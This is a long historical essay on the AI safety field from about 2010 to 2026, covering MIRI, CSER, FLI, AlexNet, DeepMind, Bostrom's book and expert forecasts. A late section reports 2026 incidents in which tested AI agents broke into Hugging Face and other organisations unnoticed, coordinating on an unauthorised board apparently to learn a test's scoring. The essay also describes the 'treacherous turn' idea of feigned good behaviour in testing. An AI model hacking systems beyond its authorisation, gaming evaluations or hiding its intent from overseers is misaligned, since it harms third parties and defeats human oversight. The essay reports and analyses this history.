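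The institute also gave up much of its work. It spun off its rationality courses as the Center for Applied Rationality, which Salamon left to run. In December 2012 it sold the Singularity Summit to Singularity University, a Silicon Valley teaching organisation co-founded by Kurzweil. It put most of the proceeds into a fund for researchers working on friendly AI, according to MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013). Muehlhauser told supporters that the institute had built a large enough community to say "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research" (Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012)).

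As part of the sale, the institute agreed to change its name, and in January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Researchers had warned that they might feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or "partisan" (MIRI, 2013). The new name also dropped the word "Singularity", which had led many people to confuse Yudkowsky's ideas with Kurzweil's.

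In April the institute announced that it would do less public outreach and concentrate on mathematics. MIRI (2013) gave two main reasons for choosing mathematics over strategic research. Good strategic research was hard to buy because very few people knew enough to do useful work on it. Academics also had to accept several disputed assumptions before they would take such research seriously, but a mathematician could work on a clearly stated problem without believing that it mattered to human survival. When the institute posted a draft of one result, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers commented within hours. This was a promising sign, because academics had barely cited the institute's papers.

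### Trusting a successor

The institute called its leading example of such a problem the Löbian obstacle. It arises for a machine that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the new version is safe.

Suppose that the machine proves things by a set of rules *T*, and write □*P* for "*T* proves *P*". Before the machine builds a successor that uses the same rules, it would like to know that anything the successor proves is true. For every statement *P*, it wants to prove

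□*P* → *P*.

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that if a formal system *T* proves "if *P* is provable in *T*, then *P*", then *T* also proves *P*. A machine that could prove its successor reliable about every statement could therefore prove every statement, including false ones, and its proofs would be worthless. A machine can safely trust a successor that uses weaker rules, but then each generation must use weaker rules than the last.

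In November 2012 Yudkowsky spent a week working on related questions with Berkeley student Paul Christiano and two Google employees, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. Alfred Tarski had proved in the 1930s that a consistent, sufficiently expressive formal language can't define truth for its own sentences. The four replaced truth with probability and found that a system can hold very nearly accurate beliefs about its own probabilities. The institute was pleased with the result and planned more small workshops, at about $5,000 each.

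This was real mathematics that outsiders could check, which answered one of the old complaints about the institute. Its relevance to future machines was less certain, because it applied to idealised programs that act on proofs. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), one participant thought that the easiest and fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". Such a machine would look very different from one designed for safety from the start. Only weeks before the first workshop, a neural network had given AI researchers good reason to share this participant's view.

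### New institutes

In 2011, Seth Baum, who had surveyed attendees of the 2009 AGI conference, and Tony Barrett started the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in the United States. It worked on AI among other dangers and stayed much smaller than FHI.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge grew out of a conversation in a Copenhagen taxi in 2011, when Jaan Tallinn told Huw Price that he thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving AI as of heart disease or cancer. The two founded CSER with Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, and announced it in November 2012. It had no premises or long-term funding at that point, according to *Update on the establishment of Cambridge’s Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, and the founders spent the next nine months turning the idea into an organisation. This probably explains why some accounts date CSER to 2012 and others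 to July 2013.

The press still joked about AI risk. In *I, For One, Welcome Our New Robot Overlords*, the magazine Reason wrote that FHI was meeting to prevent "a future robot uprising". But a Cambridge philosopher and the Astronomer Royal were harder to dismiss as cranks than the Singularity Institute had been. The institute cited their prestige as a reason to cut its own outreach.

In spring 2014 the physicist Max Tegmark, Tallinn and several others founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in the Boston area. Vassar had got to know Tegmark, among other academics, while running the Singularity Institute. Tallinn had also helped found CSER, so the new organisations were largely the work of people the old community had already persuaded.

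### AlexNet

The winning entry in the 2011 ImageNet contest used hand-designed features and had a top-5 error of 25.8%. In October 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, all from Toronto, entered a neural network now called AlexNet. Its error was 16.4%, or 15.3% with extra training images. The second-place team's error was 26.2%.

AlexNet learned its own features from the pixels of photographs. It had about 60 million adjustable weights in eight layers, the first five of which were convolutional, like those in LeCun's networks. Krizhevsky trained it on 1.2 million photographs for five to six days, using two graphics cards.

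One change addressed the old difficulty that corrections shrink on their way back to the first layers. The units in many earlier networks squeezed their output into a fixed range, with a curve whose slope is never more than a quarter. AlexNet's units instead computed

*f*(*x*) = max(0, *x*),

which passes a positive number on unchanged. The slope is then 1, so the unit doesn't weaken the correction at all. In a test on smaller pictures, a network with these units learned about six times as fast as one with conventional units. A network with 60 million weights can also memorise its training pictures without learning anything general. To prevent this, the team trained on shifted and mirrored copies of the photographs and, in a technique called dropout, randomly switched off half the units in two of the layers at each step.

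Few of these ideas were entirely new, but the combination of a large network, fast chips and more than a million labelled photographs was new. Convolution dated from the 1980s, and Schmidhuber's group had already trained deep networks on graphics cards. Krizhevsky and his colleagues found that removing any middle layer made the results worse, and they expected faster chips and larger datasets alone to improve them. A year later most teams in the contest used similar networks.

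The result also convinced companies. Google hired all three of AlexNet's creators in 2013, Facebook hired LeCun at the end of that year, and the Chinese search company Baidu hired Andrew Ng in 2014. Researchers who had been wrong about neural networks had reason to be less sure of their other judgments about what was far off, even though a better program for naming objects in photographs is no evidence that machines will redesign themselves.

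### DeepMind's Atari player

In December 2013 DeepMind's researchers described a program that learned to play Atari video games from the screen and the score. Nobody told it the rules or what the objects on the screen were. It used a neural network to estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total future score it could expect if it made the move *a* in the situation *s*. After each move, it adjusted the network to bring that estimate closer to

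*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′),

where *r* is the points it had just won, *s*′ is the new situation, the maximum is over the moves *a*′ available there, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant points count for less. By repeating this, the program gradually learned which moves led to points much later.

Successive screens are almost identical, which makes them poor training material. The program therefore stored its recent experience and trained on random samples of it. This resembles the replay during sleep that Hassabis had talked about at the 2010 Singularity Summit.

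The same design learned seven games, beating earlier programs at six and an expert human player at three, including Pong. It was far behind people at games that needed longer plans, such as Space Invaders. DeepMind published results for 49 games in February 2015, and the program reached at least three-quarters of a professional tester's score on more than half of them. A separate network had to be trained for each game, but researchers no longer had to choose by hand what the program should notice in each new task.

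Google announced on 26 January 2014 that it had bought DeepMind for a reported $400 million or more. At the same time, it agreed to set up an AI ethics board. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, people believed Legg, Hassabis, Thiel and Tallinn had helped bring this about. Google did not say who sat on the board, so outsiders couldn't judge whether it did anything. Google made the promise months before Bostrom's book appeared or Hawking and Musk spoke out, so it seems to have come from the concerns of DeepMind's founders and early investors, not from public pressure.

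### *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in the summer of 2014, put the whole argument in one place. Goertzel and Karnofsky had complained that they couldn't find such an account.

Much of the book develops older ideas. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He was answering people who shared Goertzel's intuition that a very intelligent machine would not pursue a stupid goal. His instrumental convergence thesis generalises Omohundro's drives. He also coined "treacherous turn" for the danger that a machine will only pretend to be benevolent while it is weak, in which case good behaviour during testing would be little evidence that it is safe.

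Bostrom also wrote a simple equation for the speed of an intelligence explosion:

d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*.

Here *I* is the machine's intelligence, *O* is the amount of skilled effort spent improving it, and *R*, which Bostrom called recalcitrance, is how hard it is to improve. Suppose that people contribute a constant effort *c* and the machine contributes an effort equal to *I*, so that *O* = *c* + *I*. If *R* stays constant, growth is exponential, and the machine contributes most of the effort once *I* exceeds *c*. If *R* instead rises in proportion to *I*, *I* eventually grows at a constant rate and there is no explosion. Hanson and Yudkowsky had in effect disagreed about how *R* would change. Bostrom thought that *R* might well be low near the human level, but he had no way to measure it either.

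Bostrom's *Superintelligence* became a *New York Times* bestseller. Many AI researchers criticised it, and some dismissed it as philosophy. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who had been a member of Horvitz's panel, asked AAAI fellows when they expected superintelligence to arrive. Of the 80 who replied, 67.5% answered "more than 25 years" and 25% "never". Etzioni concluded that the experts did not regard it as a threat. But someone who expected superintelligence in 30 years would also have answered "more than 25 years", and Bostrom had not claimed that it would come sooner. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied that the book's case rested on its explanation of why superintelligent AI might do great harm and why preparations should start early, not on a prediction that it was imminent.

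### Famous names and an open letter

The 2009 edition of Russell's textbook with Norvig was the first to mention friendly AI and cite Yudkowsky. In April 2014, as a Hollywood film about an uploaded mind was opening, Russell published a short article with Tegmark, Stephen Hawking and the physicist Frank Wilczek. They warned readers not to dismiss superintelligent machines as science fiction. They wrote that the effect of AI depends in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all".

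Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter that August and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he told an audience at MIT that AI was probably humanity's "biggest existential threat" and compared building it to summoning a demon. Hawking told the BBC in December that AI could end the human race, and Bill Gates expressed concern in January 2015. None of the three was an AI researcher, but newspapers that would not have covered a Singularity Institute paper put their remarks in headlines, often with a picture of a robot from the *Terminator* films.

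From 2 to 5 January 2015, FLI held a private meeting in Puerto Rico for AI researchers from academia and industry, along with people who worked on AI risk. Nate Soares, who became MIRI's director later that year, called it the "turning point" at which leading academics began to focus on the problem. Soares had a stake in this view, but the attendees did publicly call for research afterward.

Their open letter called for work to make AI "robust and beneficial". Russell, Norvig, Horvitz, Selman, Hinton and LeCun signed it, as did Hawking and Musk. The letter didn't mention extinction. A longer accompanying document listed research topics ranging from employment and the law to methods of keeping control of a superintelligent machine. It quoted the panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion, but pointed out that the probability doesn't have to be high to justify a modest amount of research,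 just as people insure their houses against fires they don't expect.

A signature is therefore good evidence that a researcher thought safety deserved some work, but not that they feared a catastrophe. LeCun, for example, signed while publicly playing down the danger.

Musk gave FLI $10 million for research the same month. Nearly 300 teams applied for the first round of grants, and in July FLI announced about $7 million for 37 of them. Researchers at FHI received $1.8 million of this.

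### The people who were not persuaded

In March 2015 Ng said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. He had sat on Horvitz's panel six years earlier and had since helped start Google's deep learning group, so he knew the recent progress well.

Ng's comparison holds if people will see the problem coming and have time to deal with it. A colony on Mars would take many years to become crowded, and the colonists would notice. Russell later answered that AI researchers were more like people planning to move the whole human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there. He and Ng were repeating Yudkowsky and Goertzel's disagreement about whether early systems would give people a chance to learn.

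Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, the best-known pioneers of deep learning, also played down the risk at first. One researcher who entered the field as a student in those years recalled that his colleagues dismissed Russell as a practitioner of "good old-fashioned AI", the methods that neural networks were replacing. Bengio soon came to think it reasonable for a few people to study the subject. By about 2016, strangers at conferences no longer mocked the student when he said he worked on AI safety, but politely changed the subject, as though he belonged to a cult. This is one person's memory, but it is consistent with the open letter, which many researchers could sign without changing what they worked on.

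### What moved opinion

Five years after co-chairing Horvitz's panel, Selman described a "change in sentiment among a good fraction of AI researchers" in slides that FLI published. He attributed this mainly to machine perception, which was finally good enough to use with older methods of planning and reasoning. His example was a project in which robots learned to recognise human activities from video and planned sequences of hundreds of actions. He also mentioned commercial interest "at a scale never seen before in our field" and large datasets labelled by the public.

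He didn't claim that general intelligence was close. Given a sentence saying that a large ball crashed through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam", programs still lacked the common sense to know that "it" meant the table. He also saw no agreement about what to do. Researchers might support a ban on autonomous lethal drones, but restricting the underlying techniques, such as face recognition, would be much harder. He preferred to build safeguards into AI systems, such as provable limits on their behaviour or separate programs to monitor them.

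Selman doesn't list Bostrom's book, Hawking or Musk among the reasons for the change. As a computer scientist, he may have found technical reasons more natural to give than social ones, but he was well placed to explain a change among his colleagues, and his account fits the timing. Good had published the argument in 1965, and Oxford University Press had published Yudkowsky's version in 2008, without much effect on AI researchers, and the main thing that had changed by 2014 was the state of AI.

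But progress in AI can't fully explain the growing concern, because the people closest to it were among the least worried. Ng, Hinton and LeCun had done more than almost anyone to make neural networks work, while Russell, who was worried, had mostly worked on other methods. Progress made powerful AI easier to imagine, but whether researchers worried about it depended on what they thought it would do. The AI safety community had spent a decade developing an argument about that, and Bostrom's book presented it just as progress had given people a reason to read it.

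The book can't have started the change, since Google's ethics board, FLI and the April article all came before it, although it could have influenced a small circle earlier because Bostrom had circulated drafts since 2011. It mattered more for people such as Musk, who had money and a large audience. The famous supporters probably made the subject less embarrassing to discuss, but they also attracted publicity that annoyed many AI researchers. Russell probably had more influence on his colleagues than Hawking did, because he had co-written their textbook and they couldn't say he didn't understand AI.

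### The money

Funding came too late to have caused the change. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates that the field spent $1.75 million in 2014, almost all of it at FHI and MIRI. That was roughly two to three times what those two institutes had spent on AI risk in 2010, and less than 0.5% of what Google paid for DeepMind. Spending rose to $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016.

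These figures cover organisations and projects that explicitly aimed to reduce the risk from superintelligent machines. For those that also did other work, the figures include only a share of the budget. They leave out mainstream research on checking and controlling software, some of which may have been just as useful. The estimates for companies are very rough because they rest on an assumed cost of $300,000 per person and on conversations about how researchers spent their time.

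The estimates count spending rather than pledges, and assume that the teams with FLI grants spent nothing in 2015. Growth that year came mostly from MIRI and the first safety researchers at companies. The estimates also assume that the teams spent 37% of the $7 million in 2016, which would be about $2.6 million, or four-fifths of that year's increase. Musk's gift therefore did little to make AI safety respectable before 2015, but it soon paid academics to work on the subject. At the end of 2016, MIRI still had the largest technical group in the field, with seven research fellows.

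## How the forecasts and doubts of 2010 have fared

Seven groups surveyed between 2009 and 2013 gave median years from 2020 to 2028 for a 10% chance of human-level AI. By late 2026, only the 2028 estimate, from FHI's conference, was still in the future. The years they gave for a 50% chance, 2035 to 2050, are all still ahead, so nobody can yet say whether the main forecasts were right. Many of the doubts are easier to check, because researchers in 2010 could name particular things that machines couldn't do.

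### The dates that have passed

A 10% date can pass without making the forecaster wrong. Someone who gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2022 gave a 90% chance to what actually happened. A sceptic who allowed only 1% did better, but the ratio between them is just

0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1.

Because human-level AI had not arrived by 2022, an observer who had trusted the sceptic and the other forecaster equally should now trust the sceptic very slightly more. If it had arrived, the observer should have favoured the other forecaster by ten to one.

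This comparison assumes that human-level AI doesn't exist yet, which some people now dispute. When OpenAI released its Astra model in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, hinted that the model might begin the era of AGI, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. In early October the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, defining AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. Of those researchers, 22.3% said such a system already existed and another 24.3% expected one within two years, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll.

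Whether machines have reached the forecast milestone depends on which of the older definitions is used. No machine meets Müller and Bostrom's definition, because none can replace nurses, cooks and electricians. People may agree much sooner that a machine has met Kruel's, which covered only scientific and technical work. If holding an ordinary conversation is enough to pass the Turing test, programs reached the AGI conference poll's milestone long before its median date of 2040.

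### Why the medians moved later and then earlier

Since 2016, AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. It asks when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when they will be able to do every occupation. The fourth set of results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026 but is based on answers from December 2024.

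| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance: every task | 50% chance: every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The median forecast apparently moved 21 years later, from 2040 in Müller and Bostrom's combined sample to 2061 in the 2016 survey, while neural networks were repeatedly breaking records. Researchers had noticed the progress. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 survey, 65% said their field had advanced faster in the second half of their careers, and 11% said the first half.

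The date was later probably mostly because the question and the respondents had changed. "Every task" is a harder standard than Müller and Bostrom's "most human professions". Many of their responses had also come from AGI enthusiasts, whereas AI Impacts polled researchers who had published machine learning papers. Forecasts also differed between groups in a 2017 poll by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, which AI Impacts lists. The median date for a 50% chance was 2039 among non-experts, 2061 among AI experts and 2065 among robotics experts.

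The move to earlier dates is better evidence that researchers changed their minds, because AI Impacts kept its questions nearly identical. The median forecast for when machines could do every task moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. But AI Impacts widened its sample in 2023 from two conferences to six conferences and journals, which may explain part of the change.

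Some forecasters had changed their estimates sooner. On Metaculus, a site that scores predictions from thousands of people, the predicted date for one form of general AI fell from 2055 to 2033 after OpenAI's language model GPT-3, rose again, and dropped sharply in April 2022. Scott Alexander reports in *Through a Glass Darkly* (June 2023) that most commenters attributed the second drop to PaLM, a Google language model. PaLM worked much like GPT-3 but had used more computing power, and its results suggested that networks would keep improving as they grew.

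Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy revived Moravec's approach in 2020. She estimated how much computing power it would take to train as well as run a machine comparable to the brain, and when somebody would be able and willing to pay for it. Her median date was 2052. Two years later she moved it to 2040, partly because language models had impressed her more than she expected.

Waiting alone would have pushed the dates later. Take Müller and Bostrom's combined medians of 2022, 2040 and 2075 for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and draw straight lines between them. They imply a 19% chance of human-level AI by 2026. If it hasn't arrived, the new median is the year by which the old chance would have reached

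0.19 + (1 − 0.19)/2 ≈ 0.59,

which is about 2048. A forecaster from 2012 who learned nothing except that the machine hadn't come should therefore have added eight years. The researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed moved the other way after 2022, so recent progress must have more than made up for the wait.

Their exact dates still deserve little trust. In the latest survey, the median date for automating every occupation was 56 years after the date for every task. It shouldn't be later, because machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. The response rate was also only 10%, and researchers at leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

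The Forecasting Research Institute runs another panel, a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists and other specialists described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the panel's forecasts from that spring. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If it did arrive by then, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good record of prediction, expected it in 2047. The expert figures imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), whereas the guests at FHI's conference in 2011 had given 50% by the same year. But the newer definition was much stricter, since it required a machine to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

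### Smaller forecasts that came due

AI Impacts also asked its respondents when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. By Alexander's count, the dates given in 2016 were too early for six of these and too late for six others. The respondents correctly predicted that AI would write a good high-school history essay in 2023.

A mostly new group of researchers answered the same questions in 2022 and did much worse. By mid-2023 machines had reached nine of the milestones, all earlier than the median forecast. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so soon. Machines had reached some of the nine before the survey went out. A program had beaten poker champions in 2019, but the median respondent did not expect one that could win the World Series of Poker until 2027. ChatGPT appeared three months after the survey and met five milestones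 that respondents had placed four to ten years away.

Over the six years between the surveys, the median milestone date moved three years later. Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a number of years away that sounded reasonable, whatever year they were asked. If so, the 2016 group may have done well partly by luck, and the dates collected around 2010 probably had no firmer basis.

### What machines couldn't do in 2010

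The doubts about vision and language were wrong if they meant that machines would take many decades to become useful at either. Claire Cardie's answer to Hanson in 2013 implied that, at a steady pace, language processing would need another 80 years to reach human level. Progress was clearly not steady. By 2023, ChatGPT could write a school essay and answer open-ended questions, though it still made mistakes no educated person would make.

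The doubt about a general method has also proved wrong. In May 2022 DeepMind described Gato, a neural network that used the same weights to play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. By contrast, almost nothing in NEC's 2010 vision program was useful for IBM's Watson, or vice versa. By September 2026, companies were using AI agents to edit documents, answer email and make sales calls, although the agents still made errors, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

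METR, a group that tests AI systems, times how long tasks take a skilled person, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Its estimate for GPT-4, released in March 2023, was 3.5 minutes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview as at least 16 hours, and cautions that METR's tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. Most of these tasks involve software, so the estimates are little evidence of how well models would do at work such as nursing or plumbing.

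Progress in mathematics was a larger surprise. In 2016 the median researcher expected machines to prove theorems publishable in top journals in 2066. In 2023, according to VentureBeat, researchers expected this in 22 years, and expected machines to solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 27. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) discusses the announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many of the manuscripts came with proofs that a computer can check, but OpenAI said the rest could contain errors. Mathematicians will need time to decide how many are correct and important. If even a few meet the standard of a top journal, the 2016 median was about 40 years too late.

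Some doubts have held up longer. According to Alexander's list of June 2023, machines still couldn't fold laundry as well as the best humans, assemble any Lego set or beat the best runners over five kilometres. Allen and Greaves were also right that understanding the brain would be slow. But engineers built language models without that understanding, so the "complexity brake" didn't slow their work.

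### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the researchers running the test didn't know. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined the attack. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

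Other developers soon reported similar cases. Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026).

These incidents fall far short of the intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control that Horvitz's panel doubted in 2009, so they don't prove the panel wrong. OpenAI lost track of some of its agents for about a week, and moved to contain them when it realised they had probably carried out the attack. The agents didn't take over the company or the internet, and breaking into a computer doesn't require a machine to redesign itself.

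They do count against the comfort that it wanted scientists to express. Hundreds of programs coordinated an attack that their developer had not authorised or noticed, apparently to learn about a test. This resembles the technical failure that Yudkowsky described in 2006, in which a machine does something other than what its designers intended. It also fits part of Omohundro's argument, because access to an outside system can be useful for a goal unrelated to it. But METR's finding about the scoring program is not evidence that the agents were trying to preserve themselves.

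The panel's more practical advice has held up well. Its members called for research on the range of ways a complex system might behave, and worried about criminals using AI to impersonate people. In the 2024 survey, 83% of researchers thought that AI's help in spreading false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46% thought the same of powerful AI with badly set goals.

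Researchers' support for safety research has also grown. In 2016, 47% wanted the field to give it higher priority. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that 68% did in a 2019 survey. In 2024, 72% wanted more safety research. The median respondent to the AI Impacts survey that year gave a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, up from 5% in 2023. However, when another group of researchers asked more than 4,000 of their colleagues an open question about their concerns, only 3% named existential risk as their main one.

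Opinion about an explosion remains divided. In 2016 half of respondents gave the argument for one no more than a 40% chance of being broadly correct, and 29% gave it more than 60%. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examined the possibility in detail. Horvitz, who had convened the panel, was a co-author, as were Hinton, Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called its latest update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", a title listed in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). Readers can check this forecast soon, but it isn't evidence that an explosion has begun.

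### What the early community got wrong

The Singularity Institute's founders feared nanotechnology, but nobody has built the tiny self-copying robots they had in mind. The closest achievements are in biology. In 2010 a chemically synthesised genome controlled a bacterial cell, and in 2026 researchers combined DNA replication with the production of membrane fats. These are steps towards an artificial cell, which is very different from a robot that could consume the planet.

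Most of the group also misjudged how people would build AI. Yudkowsky expected it to come from a deep insight into intelligence and a program that would rewrite its own code. Instead, engineers built larger neural networks and trained them with more data and computing power. Cireşan and his colleagues had some evidence for this approach in 2010, but the institute's researchers were working on decision theory and provably stable goals.

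Yudkowsky has since changed his argument to fit neural networks. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he and Soares now argue that engineers "grow" these networks without being able to inspect their plans. This weakens the hope for a proof of safety but strengthens the worry that designers won't know what goal a machine has learned. The change is reasonable, but the early institute doesn't deserve credit for having foreseen the technology.

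Its mathematics has had little direct use. The Löbian obstacle arises for a program that acts only on proofs about its successor, which today's chatbots and agents don't do. Armstrong's indifference method requires designers to write a precise correction into a machine's goal, but a trained network has no line of code that contains its goal. The theorems may still matter for some future design. The people who did the work have influenced modern AI more than the theorems have. Christiano, who helped with the 2012 result on probability and truth, later helped develop a way to train models on human judgments of their answers, which became a standard method for chatbots. In September 2026 he warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

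The community's forecasts have a mixed record. The institute guessed that it would build superintelligence in 2008 or 2010, and it did not. Hanson expected whole brain emulation to come first, but it has not arrived, and neither he nor most AGI researchers thought neural networks were the most likely route. His claim that innovations spread has held up better so far, since several companies have built agents capable of similar break-ins. Yudkowsky was right that people would let powerful programs act without approval, whereas Karnofsky had hoped such programs would remain tools.

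Legg's forecasts have fared better than most. He expected a "proto-AGI" by the end of 2019, and Gato, which had most of the abilities he expected, arrived about two and a half years later. He also gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by about 2027, and that forecast is still open. By 2026 Bengio, who had once criticized Legg's dates, was telling audiences that researchers had expected AI in "decades or centuries" but that it might take only a few years.

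### People who still expect a long wait

Many researchers still don't expect superintelligence soon. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that in the Cybernews poll of 103 people, 52.4% thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, and 69.6% thought superintelligence would. 12.7% thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away. The poll is too small to establish what the field believes, but clearly not everyone who works on AI shares the companies' expectations.

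The case for a long wait no longer depends on AI programs being able to do only one thing. Alexander gives AGI a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, but sets out the strongest reasons for later dates in *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten. AI may have trouble learning continuously on the job, a shortage of computing power may slow progress, and improvement may become harder near the top of the human range because there are fewer examples to learn from. Current models can answer difficult physics questions but still make mistakes about their situation, so passing an exam doesn't show that they can do a physicist's job.

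The Forecasting Research Institute's experts have also been more cautious than company leaders. In 2025 the average expert thought that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that events had most closely followed the institute's "rapid" scenario. People first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but the institute corrected the wording after a reader objected, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*. In 2026 the institute warned that recent test results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

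Bold forecasts have failed too. In late 2024 Elon Musk predicted that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. That year ended without general agreement that this had happened. Sceptics have been just as hasty. Lovely reports in *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo* that after GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, two White House advisers declared the warnings about imminent AGI wrong. One disappointing model wasn't enough to show that the warnings were wrong, and within a year OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

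### What a careful person could have believed in 2010

It was reasonable in 2010 to doubt that superintelligence would arrive soon. Programs were narrow, the founders' forecasts had failed, and nothing in the theory of machine learning suggested that very large networks would learn so much. Even in 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, researchers who could use GPT-3 still thought essay-writing programs were years away. It would be unfair to expect people who had only the programs of 2010 to have foreseen what those researchers missed.

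But the same evidence didn't justify confidence in a late date. Someone who knows of no method can't know how long others will take to find one. Handwriting and speech results already suggested that faster computers could make an old method work, even if few people had considered them together. The most-cited AI researchers gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2024, yet most of the field treated the subject as too remote to study.

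A well-calibrated person is right about one time in ten about the things to which they give a 10% chance. A single event can't show whether someone was calibrated, but it's possible to say which beliefs fitted the evidence. The sceptic described earlier, who thought in 2009 that the wait could be anything from 10 to 10,000 years, would have put the chance of human-level AI within 20 years at

(log₁₀ 20 − 1)/3 ≈ 10%.

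This is close to the surveyed researchers' figure, though the sceptic's median date was centuries later. A careful person in 2010 could therefore have given human-level AI perhaps a 5 to 10% chance by 2030, and anything from one-third to three-quarters by 2100. Nobody knew enough to justify a figure far below 1% by 2030, or Kurzweil's confidence that it would arrive by 2029.

Even a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030, multiplied by the most-cited researchers' 8% estimate for catastrophe, gives a 0.8% risk. That would have justified far more than about twenty people's work on the danger if the work could have reduced the risk. Karnofsky doubted that anyone could do useful technical work before they knew what the machine would look like, and the fate of the institute's early mathematics partly supports his view. His doubt applied less to training researchers, working out how a machine's goals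 might go wrong, or watching neural networks more closely, because none of these required a finished design.
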